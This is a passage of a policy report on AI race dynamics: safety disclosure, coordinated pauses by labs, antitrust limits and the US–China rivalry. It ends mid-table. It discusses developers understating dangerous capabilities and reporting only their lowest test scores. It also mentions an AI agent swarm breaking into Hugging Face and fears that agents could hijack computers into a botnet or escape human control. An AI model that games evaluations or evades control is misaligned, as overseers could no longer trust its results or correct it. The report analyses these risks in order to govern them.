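Safety data can also make a race worse by showing rivals where they stand. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that a lab might learn from another's test results that it was falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. Labs do react to such news. For example, OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

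*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites that episode and models how a warning could have the same effect. In the paper's scenario, a lab finds proof that its model has a dangerous capability and decides whether to tell the public. A warning lets defenders prepare, for example by patching software. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may infer that the lab is ahead and speed up. A lab with a valuable lead loses the most from this, so it stays silent more often.

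Anything that makes reporting more attractive, such as good publicity, a subsidy or a safe harbour, counts as a reward in the model. Ding's numerical example gives these results:

| | Public warnings, smaller reward | Public warnings, larger reward | Smaller reward, with a confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report a danger they have found | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other labs that report one | 28% | 50% | 33% |
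| Chance that a rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

The larger reward produces more warnings but raises the risk of an accident, because the rival now speeds up every time. A confidential channel to defenders works much better, even though Ding assumes it prevents only two-thirds as many accidents per report. With this channel, rivals respond less often to public warnings. If they didn't, every advanced lab would switch to the confidential channel, and a public warning would no longer point to a lead worth chasing. In the same example, forcing labs to publish every dangerous finding would make the rival speed up each time. This favours compulsory but confidential reporting.

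These numbers are invented, and the changes in risk are tiny. The model also assumes that the rival can speed up. Two labs already racing at full speed cannot respond to a warning by going faster, so this kind of disclosure is most dangerous after labs have agreed to limit their pace. The experimental evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind is weak. Information can even slow a lab down, because a firm may delay its own entry to learn from its rivals' experiments (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026, *AI Safety and Competition*).

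### Why a developer might hide good results

Economists studying Soviet planning described a ratchet effect. When a factory beat its target, planners raised the target the next year, so managers avoided beating it by much. Adaptive regulation can create the same incentive. If a lab shows that it can block 99% of dangerous requests, the regulator may make 99% the minimum. ARI's proposed standards would be especially likely to create this incentive, because the regulator would draw on developers' practices and could never reduce the safety margin afterwards.

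Frequent reviews strengthen the ratchet effect. Suppose a lab that publishes a good result gains $3 million a year in extra sales until the next review. After the review, every lab has to match the result, and this requirement costs the first lab $2 million a year. If the review comes after one year, the lab gains $3 million and loses $8 million over five years, so it withholds the result. If the review comes after three years, it gains $9 million and loses $4 million, so it publishes. Frontier AI seems to need rules that are revised quickly, but frequent reviews may leave regulators with less evidence for revising them.

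Developers face a more direct temptation to skew results about dangerous capabilities. The *Expert Survey* (2025) of research priorities in AI reliability and security notes that developers can have an incentive to understate what a model can do to meet regulatory standards. They may do so without realizing it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines structured arguments that a system is safe, and warns that developers who want to reach that conclusion may test a model's hacking ability on tasks less likely to reveal it.

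Thresholds encourage a similar response from developers near them. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, unusually many firms have 49. An AI developer could train a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations and recover the lost ability through post-training. The leading labs gain too much from larger training runs to do this, so a compute threshold probably most distorts the plans of the developers just behind them. A capability threshold is easier for a leading lab to avoid. If a model scores below the threshold in half of all test runs, a lab that runs the test three times has an 88% chance of getting at least one low score to report.

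### How to collect data without these effects

As a first step, regulators could have a confidential body collect every lab's figures, publish only whether each lab is within the agreed limit, and send technical warnings only to those who need them to fix a flaw. Publishing an average of the labs' results instead would reveal much more than it seems to. If there were only two labs, each could use its own figure to work out the other's exactly, and if there were three, each could work out the average of the other two.

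Confidentiality also affects how much labs disclose. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on the British and American government institutes that test AI models, warns that companies may withhold data they are not legally obliged to provide if an institute shares it too widely. But when data is kept confidential, outsiders have to trust the judgement of the body that holds it. An independent auditor with access to the full records could reduce this problem.

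A safe harbour can encourage reporting, as it does for pilots, but Ding's results suggest applying it to confidential reports at least as generously as to public ones. When both channels carry the same reward, increasing that reward does not make rivals more likely to speed up after a public warning. The protection should cover reports of accidents and dangerous findings but not breaches of the agreed pace, or a lab could race and then escape the penalty by reporting itself. Evaluators or records of computing use could supply evidence of a lab's pace, so enforcement would not depend on labs incriminating themselves.

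Regulators of water and electricity companies have long experience with the ratchet effect. Some fix a company's targets for several years and let it keep any gains until the next review, which is hard to combine with rapid adaptation. Others base each company's target on other companies' performance, as the water regulator for England and Wales does in part. Under that system, a lab's good result would raise its rivals' requirements but not its own, so the lab would want to publish it. The method is cruder with only three or four labs, and they could agree to all report poor results.

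Regulators can reduce gaming around thresholds by making each threshold matter less. They could increase labs' duties in several small steps and require reporting well below the level at which expensive safeguards begin. They could also require labs to register each test in advance and report every run, which would stop labs from reporting only the lowest score.

An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests that developers form a mutual insurance company and police one another through it, while the government makes it easier to share incident reports. American nuclear operators set up a similar system after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. An industry body inspects plants, and a mutual insurer takes its ratings into account. An insurer owned by AI developers could charge a riskier lab more without publishing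 why, and its members would have a financial reason to catch a careless lab. But the insurer could not pay for losses greater than its members' combined wealth, so premiums would reflect only part of the danger.

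## Agreements among companies to slow down together

No current law limits how fast a lab may develop AI, so any slowdown in 2026 has depended on the labs. A lab can slow down first and hope that others follow. It can promise to slow down if its rivals do, or sign an agreement to stop when a test finds a dangerous ability. It can also ask legislators to restrict every lab at once.

### Setting an example

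Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and market pressure pushes other labs to copy it. He says the term does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

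Rivals copy a practice more readily if they give up little by adopting it. In the two-lab example, reputation alone would stop a lab from racing only if the recruits and customers it would lose by racing were worth about a fifth of the prize. Labs give up far less by publishing a safety framework or filtering dangerous requests, which may be why those practices spread between labs while Anthropic's promise to pause did not.

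Amodei admits that the strategy has a tension, because the leading company has the most influence over others but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's idea of the best safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the first race doesn't justify the second. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the strategy still works from second place. Amodei says it works less powerfully from there, but nobody has measured how much influence Anthropic would lose by slowing down.

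### Promises that depend on others

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out the company's requirements. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

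If every lab promises to slow down once the others do, they can all keep racing without breaking their promises, so someone has to get them to start at the same time. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

Labs could avoid having to commit first by signing a contract that binds nobody until enough of them have signed. Many treaties come into force this way. The hard part is deciding how many signatures are enough. Requiring every lab to join gives the least willing one a veto, but if three out of five are enough, those three have to accept that the other two may overtake them. Anthropic's phrase "at or near the frontier" doesn't settle whether Chinese companies some months behind would count.

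OpenAI's charter contains an older promise of this kind, to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the charter gives no criteria for which projects qualify or when they are close. When the leading models are nearly indistinguishable, OpenAI could claim to be just as close itself.

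### A pause triggered by a test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
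4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step gives labs a stronger incentive to test. A lab that has promised to stop even if others don't will lose ground whenever it tests thoroughly and finds a danger. It loses much less if its closest rivals have to stop too, though a lab further behind, with no similar model, could carry on and catch up.

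However, false alarms would be expensive. Suppose that five labs each test four harmless new models a year, and that each model has a 5% chance of failing. On average, there would be one false alarm a year, which could stop all five labs. The labs would soon want easier tests or a narrow definition of a "similar" model.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to make labs pause. The weakest relies on public pressure, without any commitment from the labs or anyone else. In a stronger version, the labs sign a contract with one another. In another, each lab signs a contract with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one lab's model fails. An evaluator such as METR might be the auditor. The strongest version is a law that requires labs to pause.

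### What the chief executives undertook on 12 September

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within nine hours the heads of three rival labs had endorsed it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence, in US Eastern time:

| Time | Who | What he said | What he undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Labs must slow the pace at which they improve their models | To give embedded evaluators access at once |
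| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| 12.30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | Not to sell shares to the public in 2026, so that OpenAI could concentrate on safety work |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was right, but the details needed working through | Nothing specific |

Musk's support was the biggest surprise, because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Berkowitz wrote that the moguls had "vowed to limit themselves", but none of them named a speed, a date or a model he would hold back. That night, David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the calls were a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

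OpenAI had briefly paused its own model training that summer. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced the pause, according to Axios. OpenAI was responding to an emergency and did not ask its rivals to pause too.

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, he shared the fear, which the labs' employees had voiced in July, that automated research would advance too fast for humans to control. He thought this acceleration had begun around the summer. Second, he feared a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in with more capable agents. He thought a similar swarm might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the whole internet by hijacking computers to form a persistent botnet.

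He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways. He wrote that researchers would have learned little from them about later dangers, just as psychologists would learn little about people by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers much more. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

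### Three steps, then five principles

Amodei's September plan had three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order. The first was embedded evaluators, because labs cannot trust a promise to limit the pace of development unless somebody can check it. The second was an agreement among companies in democratic countries on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third was co-ordination with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's.

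The second step has no means of enforcement unless governments supply one. In November Amodei outlined a US law based on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. It would also publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test frontier models.
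3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** A lab would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Progress in capability would have to leave time for safety work.

The government could also block a model's release, or its internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent officials from making these decisions arbitrarily or in secret. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project supports this power but expects disputes over it, because nobody can yet assess the risks precisely. To pace development, Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland would cap the computing power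 that labs use for AI research, much as the common rule does in Gan's model.

Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also opposes any protection from lawsuits for companies that merely comply with it. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

### Fourteen days and sixty to ninety

The speed limit is the most specific part of the plan. Amodei accepts that labs have long used AI for routine parts of research, such as writing code that filters data. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. A lab that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

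Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For every model that advances the frontier, it will wait before using the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff could still use the model in safety research during that time. The wait includes ten working days, half of the 20 that the European code recommends for outside evaluators to test a model.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that pretraining moved from November to January.

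Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much each measure would delay advanced AI:

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, the pretraining delay adds only two or three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, which Lifland considers slightly too low. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the legal wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A real rule would probably cover only large improvements, so a lab could weaken it by advancing in small steps.

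The delays are short partly because labs keep working while they wait. Suppose each new model makes research 50% faster than the last. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model work at two-thirds of the speed they could reach with the new one, so they lose a third of the 14 days, or about 4.7 days. Over six generations of models, the loss comes to 28 days. With waits of 60 to 90 days, it would be 120 to 180 days.

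Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks may be a large part of Anthropic's lead but delay dangerous AI by only days because research continues in the meantime. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh, though perhaps because they had fallen below their issue price the week before.

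### Critics who want labs to stop

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that Anthropic could lose control after six more generations of models, and that no progress happens during each wait. The waits would then delay the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. If research continues during each wait, as in the calculation above, the delay would be only a third as long. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h. He now thinks the proposal amounts to slowing to 85 km/h, and that the driver should stop.

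His deeper complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do. Supporters of this position call it SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin defended it in reply.

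Anthropic argues that a lone pause would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that a joint pause could bring. In early 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause, it said that otherwise "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted by Futurism. If the nearest rival is three months behind and does not react, a lab that stops for good gives the world about three more months. That is little more than Häggström's 84 days, and the lab also loses its influence.

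Supporters of SURA therefore need the "raise awareness" part to work. If a leading company shut down its research out of fear, it might shock governments into acting in a way that no essay could. Nobody has tried this, and the economic models disagree about whether rivals would slow down or speed up in response. Lifland, who takes an intermediate position, would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time for an international agreement. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing to China.

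### Critics who want no slowdown

Sacks and others object that American labs would lose their lead to countries without such scruples if they slowed down. Amodei accepts that the size of this lead limits how far democracies can slow down alone, but thinks it is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". He also asked why the companies would want rules that could bankrupt them.

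A legal rule similar to Anthropic's waiting period would delay the leading lab most. Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier, so a lab catching up with an existing model could use its own new one immediately. This difference matters because a slowdown that affected every lab equally would keep the leader ahead, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

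Amodei made a similar defence in August in an exchange with his critics (Fortune, 2026). He said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting firms with low revenue. That fairly describes a cutoff such as SB 53's, but not an agreement that the largest companies negotiate among themselves.

### Which agreements antitrust law forbids

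Antitrust law protects customers from companies that stop competing. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, meaning they consider no justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output.

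A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement to restrict output. Felstead's two papers suggest the following sorting for frontier labs, although a court would look at the details of each case:

| What the labs do | Legal position in the US |
|---|---|
| Test one another's models, share reports of accidents and near misses, or build models together for safety research | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
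| Exchange release dates, pricing plans or customer data along with safety findings | Risky, because it can help them to collude |
| Set a minimum price to pay for safety work | Illegal per se |
| Agree that one lab will serve businesses and the other consumers | Illegal per se |
| Pause independently, with no agreement | Little risk |
| Sign a contract with one another to pause | Considerable risk of being illegal per se |
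| Sign separately with a common auditor who can trigger a pause for all | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| Pause because a law requires it | Lawful |

OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried some of the safer forms of cooperation. In 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Testing unreleased models would reveal more about coming dangers, but each lab might also learn what its rival was about to sell.

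A safety motive may not make a pause lawful, even under the rule of reason. In the 1970s an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* as "a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the labs, but labs can't count on this leniency.

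A pause can last only if each lab makes a firm commitment, tells the others what it finds, submits to checks and faces consequences for cheating. Those same features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. An arrangement loose enough to be clearly lawful would hardly deter a lab that wants to race.

Losing such a case would be expensive because successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. To use invented figures, if a court decided that a six-month pause had cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month each, the loss would be $600 million and the award $1.8 billion. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers across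 the country.

The plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down together, not to any company slowing down by itself. They rely on the public exchange of 12 September and the employees' statement in July. A more effective agreement would have given them a stronger case, but three of the four chief executives offered support without promising to slow anything, so the plaintiffs may struggle to show what the companies agreed to do.

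European law poses a similar problem. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that limit "technical development", except those that promote progress and share the benefits with consumers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the agreement did not fix prices. The case does not settle how the Commission would treat a pause among AI labs, because a pause would aim to make AI safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier. The EU looks favourably on joint research in which companies contribute complementary skills, which should help labs that only want to test models together.

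### Waivers, guidance or a law

In September Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations between labs. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Both positions make sense if they concern different activities, since labs can probably share test methods now but would take a serious legal risk by agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI.

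The first reactions from government were hostile. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared that the rules would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing companies co-operate. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

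The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 says the companies sought a broad exemption for a co-ordinated slowdown, much more than the waiver for conversations that Amodei had described. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

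Felstead suggests several narrower changes. A 1993 law on joint research already requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, and companies that register a project can limit damages to actual losses. But that law excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. It could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. A similar law for AI would protect exchanges of safety data but not a pause.

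The FTC and the Department of Justice could act without Congress. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent. On 23 February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into possible replacements, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked them to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours strong enforcement, recommended against any safe harbours.

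In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) adds that a lab could ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan and say whether it intends to take enforcement action. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred such guidance to a formal exemption. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

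Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports. It would be a weak basis for a joint pause, because a new administration could withdraw it and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general don't have to follow it. A legal requirement to pause would avoid this problem, since labs that obey the same law are not conspiring. If Congress enacted the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, the labs would not need an antitrust waiver to observe it.

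## Rivalry between the United States and China, and agreements that could be checked

If Congress enacted Amodei's proposed waiting period, the law would bind every lab in the United States but none in China. Opponents of a slowdown rely heavily on this point. In September President Trump told reporters that the US was "leading China on AI" and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar, *Pacing the Frontier*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

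This rivalry also intensifies the race among American labs. A government that wants to beat China has little reason to make its own labs slow down, and a lab that expects Washington to reject any limit cannot assume its domestic competitors will do so.

### Whether restraint at home hands China the lead

The argument assumes that the American lead is small enough to lose during a slowdown, and that Chinese labs would keep going at full speed. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and drop to half speed. If Chinese labs don't slow down, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts a year. But if half of Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods, Chinese labs drop to three-quarters of their speed and the lead lasts two years. How long the US could slow down without losing its lead therefore depends on how much of Chinese progress comes from copying, which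 is harder to measure than the lead itself.

The gap between American and Chinese models looks narrow on public tests. Zhou Li (2026) points to three Chinese models in the Chinese essay *From Technological Change to Global Governance*. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked fourth of 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came close to the best closed models on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software flaws.

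Zhou chose favourable results. OpenAI had said in February that SWE-bench Verified was no longer informative, partly because models had been trained on some of its problems. American labs also keep their strongest models private for months, so a comparison of public models understates their lead. The evidence is consistent with an American lead of some months in models, as most observers assume, and a much larger one in chips.

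Export controls are Washington's main tool for keeping the US lead in chips. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced that Chinese companies could buy under licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and applied them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own supply chain, though Bessent thinks they are "probably many years behind" in doing so. Moonshot and its competitors nevertheless produced their 2026 models under these controls. Zhou adds that the industry now sees electricity, more than chips, as the main obstacle to expansion. If so, the controls will matter less over time.

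Open models also weaken the case for restraint at home. All three of Zhou's examples are open-weight, and their makers charge a fraction of what American companies charge for comparable closed models. If a US law stopped an American lab from releasing a dangerous capability, people might be able to download a Chinese model with the same capability within a year. The law would mainly delay access to the capability, but that delay can still be valuable, for instance if software companies use it to repair the flaws a model like Mythos can find.

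Open weights also make Chinese labs easier to monitor. US officials can download Kimi K3 and test it without asking permission, but Chinese officials can't do the same with an unreleased American model. A Chinese lab that publishes its best work also can't build up a long private lead. This would change if Chinese labs began withholding their strongest models, as American labs do.

So the argument has some force against a long American pause, but much less against a wait of two or three months. It gives no reason to reject a limit that China would also accept.

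### What Chinese officials and journals have written

Beijing reacted coldly to the September calls for a slowdown, which it associated with a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The reaction was predictable, because Amodei's essay asked for both Chinese restraint and continued American leadership.

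Chinese writers had taken the danger seriously before then. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a commentary on the break-in, Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026). Zhong urged the world's leading AI companies to develop models prudently and fit them with guardrails. Zhong blamed the American preference for market-led development, saying it pays too little attention to safety, but also thought European regulation so strict that it holds back innovation.

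On 16 November the journal itself published a longer essay, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

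Qing Yuan devotes much of the essay to the problem that adaptive regulation tries to solve, which is that AI keeps changing while negotiators often take years to agree on one global standard. In 2026, for example, a single flaw in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries, and differing national rules on disclosure delayed the response. The essay recommends rules that governments adjust as the technology changes.

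But it doesn't call for slower development. It proposes that countries build trust by beginning with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It also rejects any single model of regulation and defends each state's right to choose its own. That would make it difficult to establish a checkable limit, because two countries can't verify a limit that each defines for itself. The essay blames "unilateral export controls" and exclusive clubs outside the United Nations for the lack of trust between major powers.

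jacquesthibs notes that some readers take the essay as the journal's own opinion, not a change of policy. Chinese labs are openly pursuing the kind of automated research that Amodei wants to slow. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

Legislation may come sooner than an international agreement. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could apply to training as well as public release, though they would not in themselves limit how fast a lab may advance. A common measure could start from training compute. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an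 NPT for AI* that an earlier draft of a Chinese AI law, like the EU's Act, tied extra scrutiny to training compute.

### Mutual sabotage or a moratorium

Two papers from the spring of 2026 model the rivalry between states and seem to reach opposite conclusions. In the first, a RAND paper titled *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the US and China can sabotage each other's progress. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but if the game is played only once, each country does better by sabotaging the other.

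An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each country grows by 3 points if neither sabotages the other. Sabotage lowers the victim's growth by 2 points and the saboteur's by 0.5, and each country values a point of lead over its rival as much as half a point of its own growth. A country that sabotages loses 0.5 points but improves its relative position by 1.5, which it values at 0.75, so it is 0.25 points better off whatever the other does. Both countries therefore sabotage, and each grows by 0.5 points instead of 3.

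Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the competition worse. In the two-lab game, repeated play helped labs to keep pacing, but the threat of retaliation failed there too once a lab could gain a decisive lead by cheating.

Only Root's last extension makes cooperation possible. It adds risks that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. In the invented example, if sabotage raised a country's own expected loss from such a catastrophe by more than 0.25, the country would stop the sabotage.

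In the second paper, Roussel and colleagues let each state either race towards superintelligence or pause. They set the value of winning safely at 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. Losing control does harm C to both states, and C can be far greater than 1. The chance of catastrophe is zero if the winner paused and 15% if the winner raced, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers.

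A simplified version shows how the outcome depends on C. Let two equally strong states each have an even chance of winning when they make the same choice, and give a lone racer an 80% chance. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), a state that pauses along with its rival expects 0.5. If it races alone, it expects:

0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.68 − 0.12C

Racing alone is therefore better only if C is below 1.5. The same method gives the other thresholds:

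| Stable outcome | C if the winner takes all (W = 1) | C if the loser keeps 30% (W = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.5 | Below 0.75 |
| Both pause, or both race | 1.5 to 7.5 | 0.75 to about 5 |
| Both pause | Above 7.5 | Above about 5 |

In the middle row, the states prefer a joint pause, but each needs to trust the other to keep to it. Sharing the winner's gains lowers both thresholds, so a promise to share the benefits of AI could partly substitute for a treaty.

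American critics worry about the case where one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and 75% if it pauses while the other races. If the other races, racing too would raise the leader's chance of a safe win only from 75% to 76.5%, but would raise the risk of catastrophe from 3.75% to 15%. The leader therefore pauses unless it hardly minds a catastrophe. If the leader pauses, the state behind can raise its own chance of winning from 10% to 25% by racing, and does so if its C is below 3. To prevent this, the leader would have to convince it that the danger is greater or make losing less painful.

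The moratorium paper argues that such a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear a loss of control. Its evidence includes the 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause and polls in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. American opinion is weak evidence about C in Beijing. The *Qiushi* essay is better evidence, though it is only one essay. The progress of 2026 may work against a pause, because it has probably made states surer that superintelligence is possible, and in the model this makes them more willing to race.

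The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, restraint is worthwhile if the shared danger is large enough, but neither shows that it is. Roussel and colleagues also make the generous assumption that a state that pauses can still win the race safely, which describes careful development better than a complete halt. They acknowledge that a moratorium could fail for lack of verification even if it were in both states' interest.

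### Deciding what to limit

An agreement has to limit something that inspectors can measure. The speed at which models gain dangerous abilities matters most for safety, but it is the hardest quantity for outsiders to observe.

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors could measure | How a state could get round it |
|---|---|---|
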